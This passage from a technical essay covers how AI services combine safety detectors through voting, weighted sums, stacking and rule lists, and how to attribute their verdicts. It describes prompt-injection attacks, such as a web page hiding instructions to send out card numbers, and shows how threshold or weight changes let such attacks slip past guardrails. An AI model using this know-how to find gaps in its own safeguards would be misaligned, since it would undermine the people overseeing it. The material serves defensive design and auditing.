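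In the last row, the majority vote is less accurate than any single detector. In each of the last two rows, any two detectors are both wrong on 5% of inputs, so an engineer who compared the detectors only in pairs could not tell the two situations apart.

The choice of k also trades false positives against missed harmful inputs. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of harmless inputs and miss 20% of harmful ones, blocking only when both fire cuts the false-positive rate to 0.25% but raises the share of harmful inputs missed to 36%. Blocking when either fires cuts that share to 4% but raises the false-positive rate to 9.75%.

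*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a general rule for the false-positive rate of "any fires". If the detectors' false alarms are independent, the combined rate follows the noisy-OR formula, with each detector's false-positive rate in place of its score. Otherwise, it lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates. Four detectors at 5% each would flag 18.5% of harmless inputs if their false alarms were independent, and between 5% and 20% otherwise. An operator with a fixed allowance for false alarms has to divide it among the detectors.

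Extra classifiers may add little. In that paper's test, the best single classifier caught 46 of 49 cases and the best pair caught 48, but adding a third did not raise the total. Each classifier's threshold stayed fixed, so part of the pair's advantage may come from a higher false-alarm rate.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) relies on this arithmetic inside a single language model. Its prompt-injection detector fires if enough of several layers in the model vote to flag the input. If each layer raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless inputs and half the layers must flag an input, the paper's upper bound on the combined false-alarm rate is about 4% for ten layers and 0.2% for twenty. But the bound assumes that the layers' errors are roughly independent. If the layers all made errors on the same inputs, the rate would stay at 10% however many layers voted.

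### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

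These figures don't translate directly to safety labels. With only two labels, two detectors that are both wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often they are wrong on the same input.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that overlap. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took a plain majority of their answers. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used

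effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy as a panel. The real panel of nine reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy and other established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so an auditor should not treat a unanimous vote as nearly certain.

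Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on a share β of inputs, no vote among them can be right on more than 1 − β, because there is no correct answer to pick on those inputs. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β, as the last two rows of the table above illustrate. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2% of questions, though this estimate rests on only 17 questions. That rate is more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

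A vote can also fall well short of the limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of them. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Comparisons like this make the single model look somewhat better than it is, because researchers pick it after seeing the answers. A service can pick its best model this way only if it has labelled examples of its own traffic.

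Voting sometimes helps. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model in three different ways to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote's accuracy would have been 94.3%, so its improvement over the best version was about an eighth of what independent errors would have given.

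Voting may also reduce some errors of safety classifiers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether four judges changed their verdicts after a rewording that should have made no difference. For every pair of judges, both flipped on less than a fifth of the items where at least one did. The paper leaves majority voting to future work, but if three judges agree at first and each flips independently on 20% of rewordings, their majority would flip on 10.4%. The benefit is smaller when the first vote is split two to one, because one judge can then reverse the result.

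### A public-service guardrail in Singapore

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested combinations of judges for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Their 929 prompts were 770 harmless ones from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks generated by automated red teaming, in which one AI system repeatedly tries to get past another's defences. Five general-purpose language models each judged whether a prompt was an attack and reported low, medium or high confidence.

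The researchers combined these answers with a weighted sum rather than a count of votes. A high-confidence "safe" scored 0, a low-confidence "safe" 0.4, a low-confidence "attack" 0.6 and a high-confidence "attack" 1.0, with medium confidence in between. For each combination of judges, they searched for the weights and cut-off that gave the best F1, a measure that balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of attacks caught. They chose these settings on four-fifths of the prompts and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating the process so that each fifth served once as the test set.

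| Number of judges | Best F1 | Combinations that beat their best smaller combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | not applicable |
| 2 | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

Going from one judge to the best three gains about 0.02, or a handful of prompts in a dataset with 159 attacks. A judge's individual strength poorly predicted its usefulness in a combination. The weakest judge slightly improved the best pair, while a stronger one from the same company made it worse. GovTech's production service uses a single judge, which takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt.

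The method also has the attribution problems of a sum. Le and colleagues point out that many settings lead to identical decisions, because each judge can return only six values. They give the example of weights of 0.4 and 0.6 versus 0.3 and 0.7, both with a cut-off of 0.8, but these settings are not quite equivalent. If the first judge returns a low-confidence "safe" and the second a high-confidence "attack", the totals are 0.76 and 0.82, so only the second setting flags the prompt. An engineer who swapped one setting for the other would unexpectedly change some verdicts.

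### Counting the verdicts of antivirus engines

Security researchers have years of experience with k-of-n rules. VirusTotal, an online service, runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines and shows how many flag it as malicious. Voting suits this case because all the engines check for roughly the same thing.

The choice of k has often been arbitrary. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 93 academic papers that explained how they turned VirusTotal results into labels. Fifty of them called a file malicious if a single engine flagged it, and only four required at least half of the engines. Few of the papers gave evidence for their choice.

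To test these rules, Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Individual labels were unstable. More than half of the changes reversed the next day, and most changes followed an update to an engine. But in 15% of cases, the label changed while the engine's version and update date stayed the same, so logging each detector's version does not guarantee that a rerun will give the same output.

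Counting votes reduced this instability considerably. The combined label was most stable when k was between 2 and 39. With k = 1, a single engine's temporary error could change the label, and with k at 40 or more, many files had vote counts close enough to the cut-off for small changes to alter their labels.

A steady label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also tested 356 files already known to be malicious or harmless. Values of k below about 15 gave a good balance between false alarms and missed malware, unless the harmless files had been scrambled to protect their code. In that case, several engines wrongly flagged the same files, and no value of k worked well. The malicious files all came from four ransomware programs, so the exact range may not apply to other malware.

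*Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed values of k fluctuated within four months, especially on recent Android apps. On those apps, requiring three or four engines to flag an app gave more accurate labels than requiring one engine or half of them. An AI service whose vendors update their detectors would also need to recheck its k periodically. Counting is still common. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, relies on VirusTotal counts and notes that one or two detections may be a false alarm, while eight or more make malware far more likely.

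The engines are also far from independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups with nearly identical labels, including one made up of GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. With k = 5, that group alone could cause a file to be labelled malicious, although its five votes may provide little more information than one. The researchers call such votes redundant and recommend giving them less weight. Relying on hand-picked reputable engines is not a sure remedy, since four of the nine engines that earlier papers had favoured often raised false alarms on scrambled harmless files.

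### Responsibility when several detectors fire

A vote with exactly k firing detectors is easy to attribute, because each of them is pivotal. If more than k fire, none is, and the test of changing one output at a time finds no cause at all. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became pivotal. If that number is m, the vote's degree of responsibility is

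1 / (m + 1)

A vote that could never become pivotal in this way has responsibility 0. (The paper writes k for this number, which already has another meaning in k-of-n.)

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters has responsibility 1. If it is 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

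For a 2-of-4 rule, the definition gives these values:

| Detectors that fire | Verdict | Responsibility of each firing detector | Responsibility of each silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow | none fired | 1/2 |
| 1 | allow | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | block | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | block | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | block | 1/3 | none silent |

An auditor can read a detector's responsibility as a safety margin. At 1/3, the block would stand even if any two of the detectors that fired had failed. Correcting a false alarm in one detector reverses the verdict if its responsibility is 1, but not if it is 1/2 or below. Under "any fires", each of the two detectors that fired on x4 has responsibility 1/2, so someone investigating the block has to look at both.

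The values are not shares of the credit, since they add up to 2 when two detectors fire and to 4/3 when four do. Shapley values, covered in the next section, do divide a result into shares. Responsibility values also don't measure the strength of the evidence, because a score of 0.81 counts the same as one of 0.99. Nor do they identify a faulty detector. Under 2-of-4, the self-harm, injection and private-data detectors each have responsibility 1 for allowing the bomb request, but they were right not to fire, and the fault lies in the rule.

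Correlated detectors can make the margin misleading. If two detectors built on the same model both fire under an "any fires" rule, each has responsibility 1/2, which suggests that one is a backup for the other, but a single flaw in the shared model could stop both from firing.

When votes are weighted, a detector's responsibility for a verdict depends on which changes an auditor considers possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters on the winning side who control 8 and 3 votes. The first has responsibility 1 and the second 1/2, because the second would become pivotal if the first split its votes evenly. A detector that either fires or stays silent cannot split its votes, so if two detectors have weights of 8 and 3 and a block requires 6 votes, the second can never affect a verdict and has responsibility 0.

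Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. An auditor judging the engineer who set a threshold therefore needs the test results the engineer had at the time, and the log of votes doesn't contain them. The definitions also leave out intentions and available alternatives, so they aren't enough to determine whether anyone acted wrongly.

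### Votes whose weights depend on the input

Fixed weights treat a detector as equally reliable on every input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, present a system that sets the weights separately for each one. SCOUT combines seven fast prompt-injection detectors with a slower judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and works as follows:

1. It finds the ten most similar inputs in a reference set of 400 and looks up how each detector performed on them.
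2. A small language model uses those results to predict which detectors will be right on the new input. SCOUT runs only those, or goes straight to the judge if there are none.
3. Each selected detector votes. Its weight reflects both its accuracy on the ten similar inputs and its accuracy overall.
4. If the weighted share of votes for either verdict reaches a set level, 87.5% in the main test, that verdict stands.
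5. Otherwise SCOUT asks the judge, unless the small model predicts that the judge will be wrong, in which case the side with more weight wins.

The main test used 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs:

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority of the fast detectors | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| Vote with fixed weights | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% |
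| Equal weights, with GPT-4o for uncertain cases | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the improvement over plain voting comes from consulting GPT-4o, which the first two methods never do. Varying the weights accounts for much less of it. SCOUT missed 16 attacks, about four fewer than the version with equal weights, and took 40% less time than running GPT-4o on every input. On three other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared SCOUT with a judge running alone, using two different judges. SCOUT missed fewer attacks in five of the six comparisons, but in the sixth it missed 13.8% of attacks while the judge alone missed 0.8%. They did not test attackers who try to mislead the system that selects the detectors.

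However, weighted voting makes the verdict much harder to trace. Suppose three detectors run, only the first fires, and blocking requires 55% of the total weight, another setting from the paper. With weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first detector has 60% of the total and SCOUT blocks the input. With weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, it has 29% and SCOUT allows the input. The detectors' outputs are the same in both cases, so a log of which detectors fired isn't enough to explain either verdict.

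To replay a verdict, an auditor would need the small model's predictions, the list of detectors that SCOUT skipped, the weights, the required level and the judge's answer, if there was one. Explaining the weights also requires the ten reference inputs. Even when the judge decides, a fast detector can be indirectly pivotal, because a different vote from it might have produced enough agreement to avoid calling the judge.

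Changing one component also affects other decisions. Updating the reference set to cover a new kind of attack can alter the weights on any input that resembles the new examples. Zhang and colleagues added two fast detectors without changing the small model, the routing rule or the required level. The share of missed attacks rose from 6.3% to 8.6% with the first detector and to 10.2% with the second, while the share of harmless inputs blocked fell from 7.2% to 5.1%.

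## Training a model to combine the detectors

Instead of choosing weights by hand, an operator can estimate them from past examples. *Stacking* trains a second model on the detectors' outputs for inputs with known correct verdicts, and that second model becomes the combiner. Wolpert introduced the idea in 1992 as "stacked generalization", and Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, worked out how to make it reliable for classification. For a service that trains its own detectors, the procedure is:

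1. Collect inputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and divide them into, say, ten parts.
2. Set one part aside, train every detector on the other nine, and record its scores on the part set aside. Repeat this for each part. Every input then has *out-of-fold* scores, which come from detectors that never saw it in training.
3. Fit the second model to predict each input's label from its scores.
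4. Choose a cut-off for the second model's output.
5. Retrain the detectors on all the labelled inputs and deploy them with the second model.

Out-of-fold scores matter because a detector may have memorised its training examples. Its scores on those examples would look nearly perfect, and the second model would learn to give it too much weight. A service that buys its detectors can skip retraining them for each fold, but it needs labelled inputs that the vendors did not train on, which may rule out public benchmarks.

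The second model is often a logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores and converts the total to a probability:

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ

Training fits the weights in the weighted sum described earlier. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which describes a detector of false statements by language models, uses the log-odds of each score rather than the score. Low scores can still offset a high one. With equal weights, the bomb request's log-odds add up to −6.6, because each score of 0.05 contributes −2.9, while the harmless handbook's add up to 0, so the bomb request ranks as less risky than the handbook. A model built from decision trees can learn a rule such as "high risk if any score exceeds 0.8", but it is harder to interpret than a weighted sum.

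Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, pool a prompt-injection detector's out-of-fold predictions to set its cut-off. They pick the cut-off with the best F1 among those that flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. They apply it to all 16 of their benchmarks because a separate cut-off for each would make the results look better than a deployed product could achieve.

### Comparisons with voting and averaging

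Ting and Witten stacked three standard learning algorithms on ten datasets. Stacking made fewer errors than a majority vote on eight of them, and its two losses were too small to be statistically significant. It helped most when the algorithms differed in quality. On one dataset, where the worst algorithm was wrong 51% of the time and the best 2.6%, the vote was wrong 13% of the time and stacking 2.5%. When the algorithms were about equally good, stacking rarely had a significant advantage. It also worked better with probabilities as inputs than with labels alone, so detectors that return only a label give it less information.

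Results with language models are more mixed. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models to find security flaws in code and stacked them using four kinds of second model. Nearly half of the code samples in the Devign dataset contain flaws, compared with about 10% in ReVeal.

| Combiner | Devign: flaws caught | Devign: F1 | ReVeal: flaws caught | ReVeal: F1 |
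|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single model with the best F1) | 65.7% | 0.611 | 31.1% | 0.352 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.1% | 0.632 | 26.8% | 0.327 |
| Logistic regression | 52.4% | 0.567 | 12.3% | 0.204 |
| Random forest | 47.0% | 0.538 | 17.1% | 0.266 |
| Support vector machine | 47.2% | 0.536 | 18.0% | 0.277 |

On ReVeal, every model trained to combine the detectors lowered both measures. Logistic regression classified 90.4% of the samples correctly, barely more than if it had labelled all the code safe. Harmful messages are usually even rarer in a chatbot's traffic than vulnerable code is in ReVeal, so accuracy would be an even worse measure there.

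Stacking nevertheless ranked first for accuracy and precision in Sun and colleagues' overall comparison. That ranking used whichever second model had the highest F1 on each dataset, and a service could not know in advance which model that would be. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because stacking combined five different models while voting combined five versions of the same one. Averaging the scores of five versions of CodeLlama-13B reached an F1 of 0.633 on Devign, slightly above the best stacked result.

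One remedy for rare classes is to give their examples more weight in training. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) stacks three language models to check financial reports against accounting standards, and weights the rarest answer about seven times as heavily as the most common one. Without the weights, the second model usually gave the most common answer. But if harmful examples count seven times as much as harmless ones, a well-fitted model overstates the odds of harm sevenfold, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 12.5%.

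*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) directly compares stacking and averaging for a guardrail that looks for prompt injections hidden in English and Bangla documents. The guardrail combines a small fine-tuned language model with a classifier that relies on short character sequences. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of attacks.

| Combiner | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | F1 | AUROC |
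|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 97.9% | 53% | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| Weighted average | 89.2% | 11% | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| Stacking, logistic regression | 70.3% | 8% | 0.811 | 0.928 |
| Stacking, boosted trees | 86.5% | 7% | 0.913 | 0.938 |

The weighted average had the best F1, with a weight tuned on separate validation data. But all three combiners have similar AUROCs, meaning they rank inputs about equally well, so most of the difference in F1 probably comes from the cut-off. This may be because the mix of inputs changed between training and testing. The training data had two harmless inputs for every attack. Muhtadi and Tazwar describe the test set as having about ten attacks for every harmless input, but a model that flagged everything was right 71.4% of the time, which implies five attacks for every two harmless inputs. By that ratio, the odds of an attack were five times higher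 in the test than in training, so if the logistic model learned from the training mix, a cut-off of 0.5 would need to fall to about 0.17. Real traffic has far fewer attacks, so a service would need to raise the cut-off instead.

### When a higher score lowers the risk

A fitted combiner can reverse the meaning of a detector. Suppose training produces these weights for the four example detectors, where W, S, P and D are the weapons, self-harm, prompt-injection and private-data scores:

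log-odds of harm = −4 + 3W + 3S + 3P − 2D

For x4, the web page with hidden instructions to send out card numbers, the log-odds are −4 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 2.70 − 1.70 = −2.55, which gives a risk of 0.07. If the private-data detector had missed the card numbers and returned 0.05 instead of 0.85, the risk would have been 0.28. Finding the private data makes the attack look safer, and x4 has the lowest risk of the six inputs.

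Correlated detectors can produce such a weight. A *suppressor* is a variable that does not predict the outcome on its own but improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use age to remove that variation and predict the disease more accurately.

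Something similar could happen with invoices and customer emails. They contain private data, and an oversensitive injection detector might also give them raised scores. Let h be the part of the injection score that comes from real attacks, and r the effect of ordinary paperwork on the private-data score. If P = h + ⅔r and D = r, then

3P − 2D = 3h + 2r − 2r = 3h

The negative weight exactly cancels the effect of the paperwork. This would reduce false alarms on invoices, so training on many invoices would favor it. But the subtraction is a mistake on x4, where the private data is what the attacker wants to steal, and a weighted sum can't make an exception for that combination.

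The weights alone don't reveal any of this. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler case with weights of 1 and −1. Someone who reads the weights as measures of importance would conclude that both inputs matter equally, although the second contains only noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses similar cases to dispute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

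### Non-negative weights and a guaranteed miss rate

The simplest remedy is to forbid negative weights. The combiner is then *monotone*, meaning that a higher score from any detector never lowers the combined risk. When Ting and Witten tested this restriction on ten datasets, it changed the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points on nine of them and lowered it by 0.6 points on the tenth. They recommend the restriction because it makes the weights easier to interpret.

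*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) uses three detectors to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous protein. One measures the similarity of the protein's sequence to known toxins, one averages the judgements of five language models on the protein's public description, and one measures the similarity of that description to those of known toxins. To combine them, Hasan fits a logistic regression, removes the detector with the most negative weight and refits, repeating this until no negative weights remain.

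Hasan then sets the cut-off by *conformal risk control*, a method that limits the expected share of harmful inputs missed. It uses n harmful examples that played no part in fitting the weights. The method chooses the highest cut-off for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where m is the number of those examples that score below the cut-off, and α is the permitted miss rate. With 55 examples and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may miss one example, since 2/56 is 3.6%, but not two, since 3/56 is 5.4%. The guarantee holds on average if future harmful inputs resemble the examples statistically.

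The test used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. In each of ten rounds, Hasan held out all the toxins from one group of related organisms, so the screener had to recognise toxins from a group absent from its reference data. The screener caught all 138 held-out toxins and flagged one of 276 harmless test entries. Sequence similarity alone would have flagged every harmless entry. The other two detectors together made no errors, and adding sequence similarity to them raised the average false-positive rate to 0.5%. The restriction on weights kept sequence similarity because its weight was positive, although it contributed mostly noise.

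The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Because the held-out toxins differ from the calibration examples, Hasan adds an estimate of that difference to the 5% limit, raising it to between 24% and 49%. Even these higher limits rely on an approximation. With about 55 calibration examples, the method cannot certify a miss rate below about 1.8% under any conditions, and a limit of 0.1% would need at least 999 examples. Hasan ran the test with a single random seed and did not consider customers who word their descriptions to evade the screener. The prompt for the language models also names some well-known toxins, which may have revealed part of the answer.

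The guarantee has another weakness for a service with several kinds of harm, because it covers all harmful inputs together. Suppose 1,000 harmful calibration inputs include 40 about self-harm. The cut-off could miss all 40 and nine others and still meet a 5% limit. A separate limit for each harm would prevent this, but each limit needs its own calibration examples.

Non-negative weights still allow compensation, as they did in hand-set sums, and removing a detector also has a drawback. If an operator removes the private-data detector from the example combiner and keeps the other weights the same, x4's risk rises to 0.30 whatever its private-data score. But the service loses its protection against private data, because a message that would have triggered only that detector no longer gains any risk. A person, not the fitting procedure, should decide whether to accept that loss.

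### Explaining a verdict afterwards

With a logistic combiner, an auditor can split the log-odds into one term per detector. Each term is the detector's weight multiplied by the difference between its score and a *baseline*, a reference score that represents nothing unusual. The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. The table shows the risk of x6, the harmless question about a hunting knife, split using the example weights, first with a baseline of zero for every detector and then with each detector's average score over the six inputs.

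| Detector | Score | Contribution, baseline of zero | Contribution, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.35 | +1.05 | +0.05 |
| Self-harm | 0.20 | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Prompt injection | 0.30 | +0.90 | −0.03 |
| Private data | 0.15 | −0.30 | +0.27 |
| *Total* | | +2.25 | −0.31 |

The two columns start from different totals, so both lead to the same log-odds of −1.75 even though the self-harm score raises the risk in one and lowers it by the same amount in the other. A baseline of zero compares the message with one in which the detectors found nothing, while the average compares it with a typical input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore recommend reporting the baseline and other assumptions with every explanation.

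Tree-based combiners don't have one fixed weight per detector, so auditors often use *Shapley values*. These start with every detector at its baseline, switch the detectors to their actual scores one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. A detector's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

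Here n is the number of detectors, S runs through every set of detectors that excludes i, and v(S) is the combiner's output when only the detectors in S have their actual scores. For a logistic combiner's log-odds, the formula gives the same terms as before.

Suppose a tree-based combiner uses only the injection and private-data detectors, and gives these risks for x4:

| Detectors with their actual scores | Risk |
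|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Prompt injection only | 0.40 |
| Private data only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the injection detector comes first, it adds 0.30 and the private-data detector adds 0.50. In the other order, the private-data detector adds 0.10 and the injection detector adds 0.70. The averages are 0.50 for injection and 0.30 for private data, which add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

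These shares explain the score but not the verdict, which also depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | What would have to return to baseline to prevent the block |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Both scores |
| 0.30 | The injection score |
| 0.80 | Either score |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. At a cut-off of 0.30, the private-data detector has a share of 0.30 but is not pivotal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a constructed example in which the input with the largest share of the score has no effect on the decision.

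Applying Shapley values to the verdict itself, with 1 for block and 0 for allow, removes that error but still gives different cases the same scores. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that two inputs each get 0.5 whether either one is enough for the decision or both are necessary. The degree of responsibility from the previous section separates these cases, giving each detector 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend listing the sets of inputs whose change would reverse the decision, excluding any set that contains a smaller one that would also reverse it. This list also gives an auditor most of what the second test of attribution requires.

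Explanations can differ even for the same score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the signs and rankings of Shapley values for one logistic model changed depending on whether the values explained the log-odds, the probability or the final decision. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that some versions give credit to inputs that the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) attributes this to one version dividing credit between correlated inputs. After an operator removes the private-data detector, such a version could still list it as a reason for a block.

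A Shapley value also doesn't show whether raising a detector's score would raise or lower the model's prediction. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), widening the range of background data reverses the sign of one input's Shapley value, although raising that input would lower the prediction with either range.

Random sampling adds further variation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same credit refusal twice with a popular program that estimates Shapley values. The top three factors all differed between the runs because the program had drawn a different background sample. A service with few detectors can avoid this by fixing the baseline and calculating the values exactly, because four detectors have only 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024.

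### What refitting changes

When a service refits its combiner on new data, every weight can change, including those of detectors that nobody touched. Suppose the example service adds many attacks like x4 to its training data and gets a new combiner:

log-odds of harm = −4.5 + 3.5W + 2.5S + 2.5P + D

With a cut-off of 0.2 before and after, the verdicts are:

| Input | Risk before | Verdict before | Risk after | Verdict after |
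|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, bomb instructions | 0.25 | block | 0.26 | block |
| x2, urging self-injury | 0.23 | block | 0.14 | allow |
| x3, moderators' handbook | 0.44 | block | 0.59 | block |
| x4, hidden instructions | 0.07 | allow | 0.27 | block |
| x5, veiled self-harm request | 0.14 | allow | 0.09 | allow |
| x6, hunting knife on a train | 0.15 | allow | 0.13 | allow |

The refit fixes x4, but the service now allows x2, the message urging self-injury. With x2's other scores unchanged, a self-harm score of 0.79 was enough to block it before the refit, but now even a score of 1.0 gives a risk of only 0.194.

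An explanation applies only to the version of the combiner that produced the decision. In the original record for x4, the private-data score contributes −1.70 to the log-odds with a baseline of zero. An auditor who recalculated it after the refit would get +0.85 and might conclude that the private-data detector had raised the log-odds of a block. The service therefore has to keep the old baseline as well as the old weights and cut-off that replay requires.

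Refitting can change the results even without new data. Logistic regression normally gives the same weights each time it is fitted to the same data, but many tree-based models involve random choices. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed could change a model's explanations, generally more so on small datasets. The best cut-off may also be unstable. In five fits on different parts of their data, Goehausen and Sousa found best cut-offs ranging from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. An input with a combined score of 0.45 could therefore be blocked under one fit and allowed under another.

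### When stacking is worth the trouble

Stacking is most useful when labels are plentiful. In Ting and Witten's tests, its advantage over the best single algorithm was significant on the four largest datasets, each with more than 3,000 examples. On two datasets with fewer than 400 examples, it did worse than two other ways of combining models. The labeled examples also have to cover the combinations of scores that matter, or the combiner may repeat the first combiner's mistake on x4.

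Logistic regression also suits detectors that overlap. If a service accidentally runs two copies of one detector, the regression can split a single weight between them, so the evidence doesn't count twice as it would in a vote. Each copy will then look half as important in the log as it would alone, so an auditor should read their contributions together.

Stacking also helps less when the classifiers give similar outputs. *Strong Lens Discoveries in DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys DR10* (2025) reports stacking two image classifiers to search for galaxies that bend light. The two were so closely correlated that stacking could do little better than a plain average.

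A service that groups its detectors by harm, as suggested for voting, can keep much of the benefit by combining its prompt-injection detectors with a fitted model instead of a vote. Refitting that model cannot make the service allow x2, because the self-harm detector still blocks x2 separately.

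## Applying rules in a fixed order

A *rule list* does no arithmetic on the scores. The service checks a series of conditions from the top, and the first condition that an input meets determines the verdict. With every threshold at 0.8, the list for the example service might be:

1. Self-harm detector fires: block, and show details of a crisis helpline.
2. Prompt-injection detector fires: block.
3. Weapons detector fires: block.
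4. Private-data detector fires: redact, which means removing the private details and letting the rest through.
5. Otherwise: allow.

| Input | Detectors that fire | Deciding rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, bomb instructions | weapons | 3 | block |
| x2, urging self-injury | self-harm | 1 | block and show help |
| x3, moderators' handbook | none | 5 | allow |
| x4, hidden instructions | prompt injection, private data | 2 | block |
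| x5, veiled self-harm request | none | 5 | allow |
| x6, hunting knife on a train | none | 5 | allow |

The list blocks the same three inputs as the "any fires" rule and misses x5 for the same reason. Unlike that rule, it attaches a name to every verdict and can respond differently to different harms.

Two detectors fire on x4. The injection rule comes first, so the service blocks the page and the private-data rule has no effect. This effect of rule order is called *masking*. If an engineer raises the injection threshold to 0.95 to reduce false alarms, the injection score of 0.90 no longer triggers a block. The check continues down to rule 4, and the service redacts the page instead. Redaction removes the card numbers, but the hidden instructions still reach the AI assistant.

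### Why the deciding rule is not the full cause

Write fⱼ = 1 if an input meets the condition of rule j, and fⱼ = 0 if it doesn't. Rule j decides the input only when

fⱼ = 1 and f₁ = f₂ = … = fⱼ₋₁ = 0

A log entry that reads "weapons rule" for x1 therefore records only one of the three conditions that produced it. The other two are that the self-harm and injection detectors did not fire. If the self-harm detector had also fired, the verdict would have been to block and show help, so that detector is pivotal for x1 even though it did not fire. If the injection detector had fired, the service would still have blocked x1, but the log would have shown a different rule.

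When more than two verdicts are possible, the smallest change that would have led to a different verdict depends on which verdict that is. The service would have redacted x4 instead of blocking it if the injection score had been below 0.8, but it would have allowed x4 unchanged only if the private-data score had also been lower. A useful record contains the deciding rule, the outputs of the detectors above it, and any lower rules whose conditions the input also met.

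To record those lower rules, the service has to run every detector, even after a match. If it stopped at the first match, as the older mode of CRS did, its log for x4 would contain no private-data score, and the engineer who raised the injection threshold could not have predicted the redaction.

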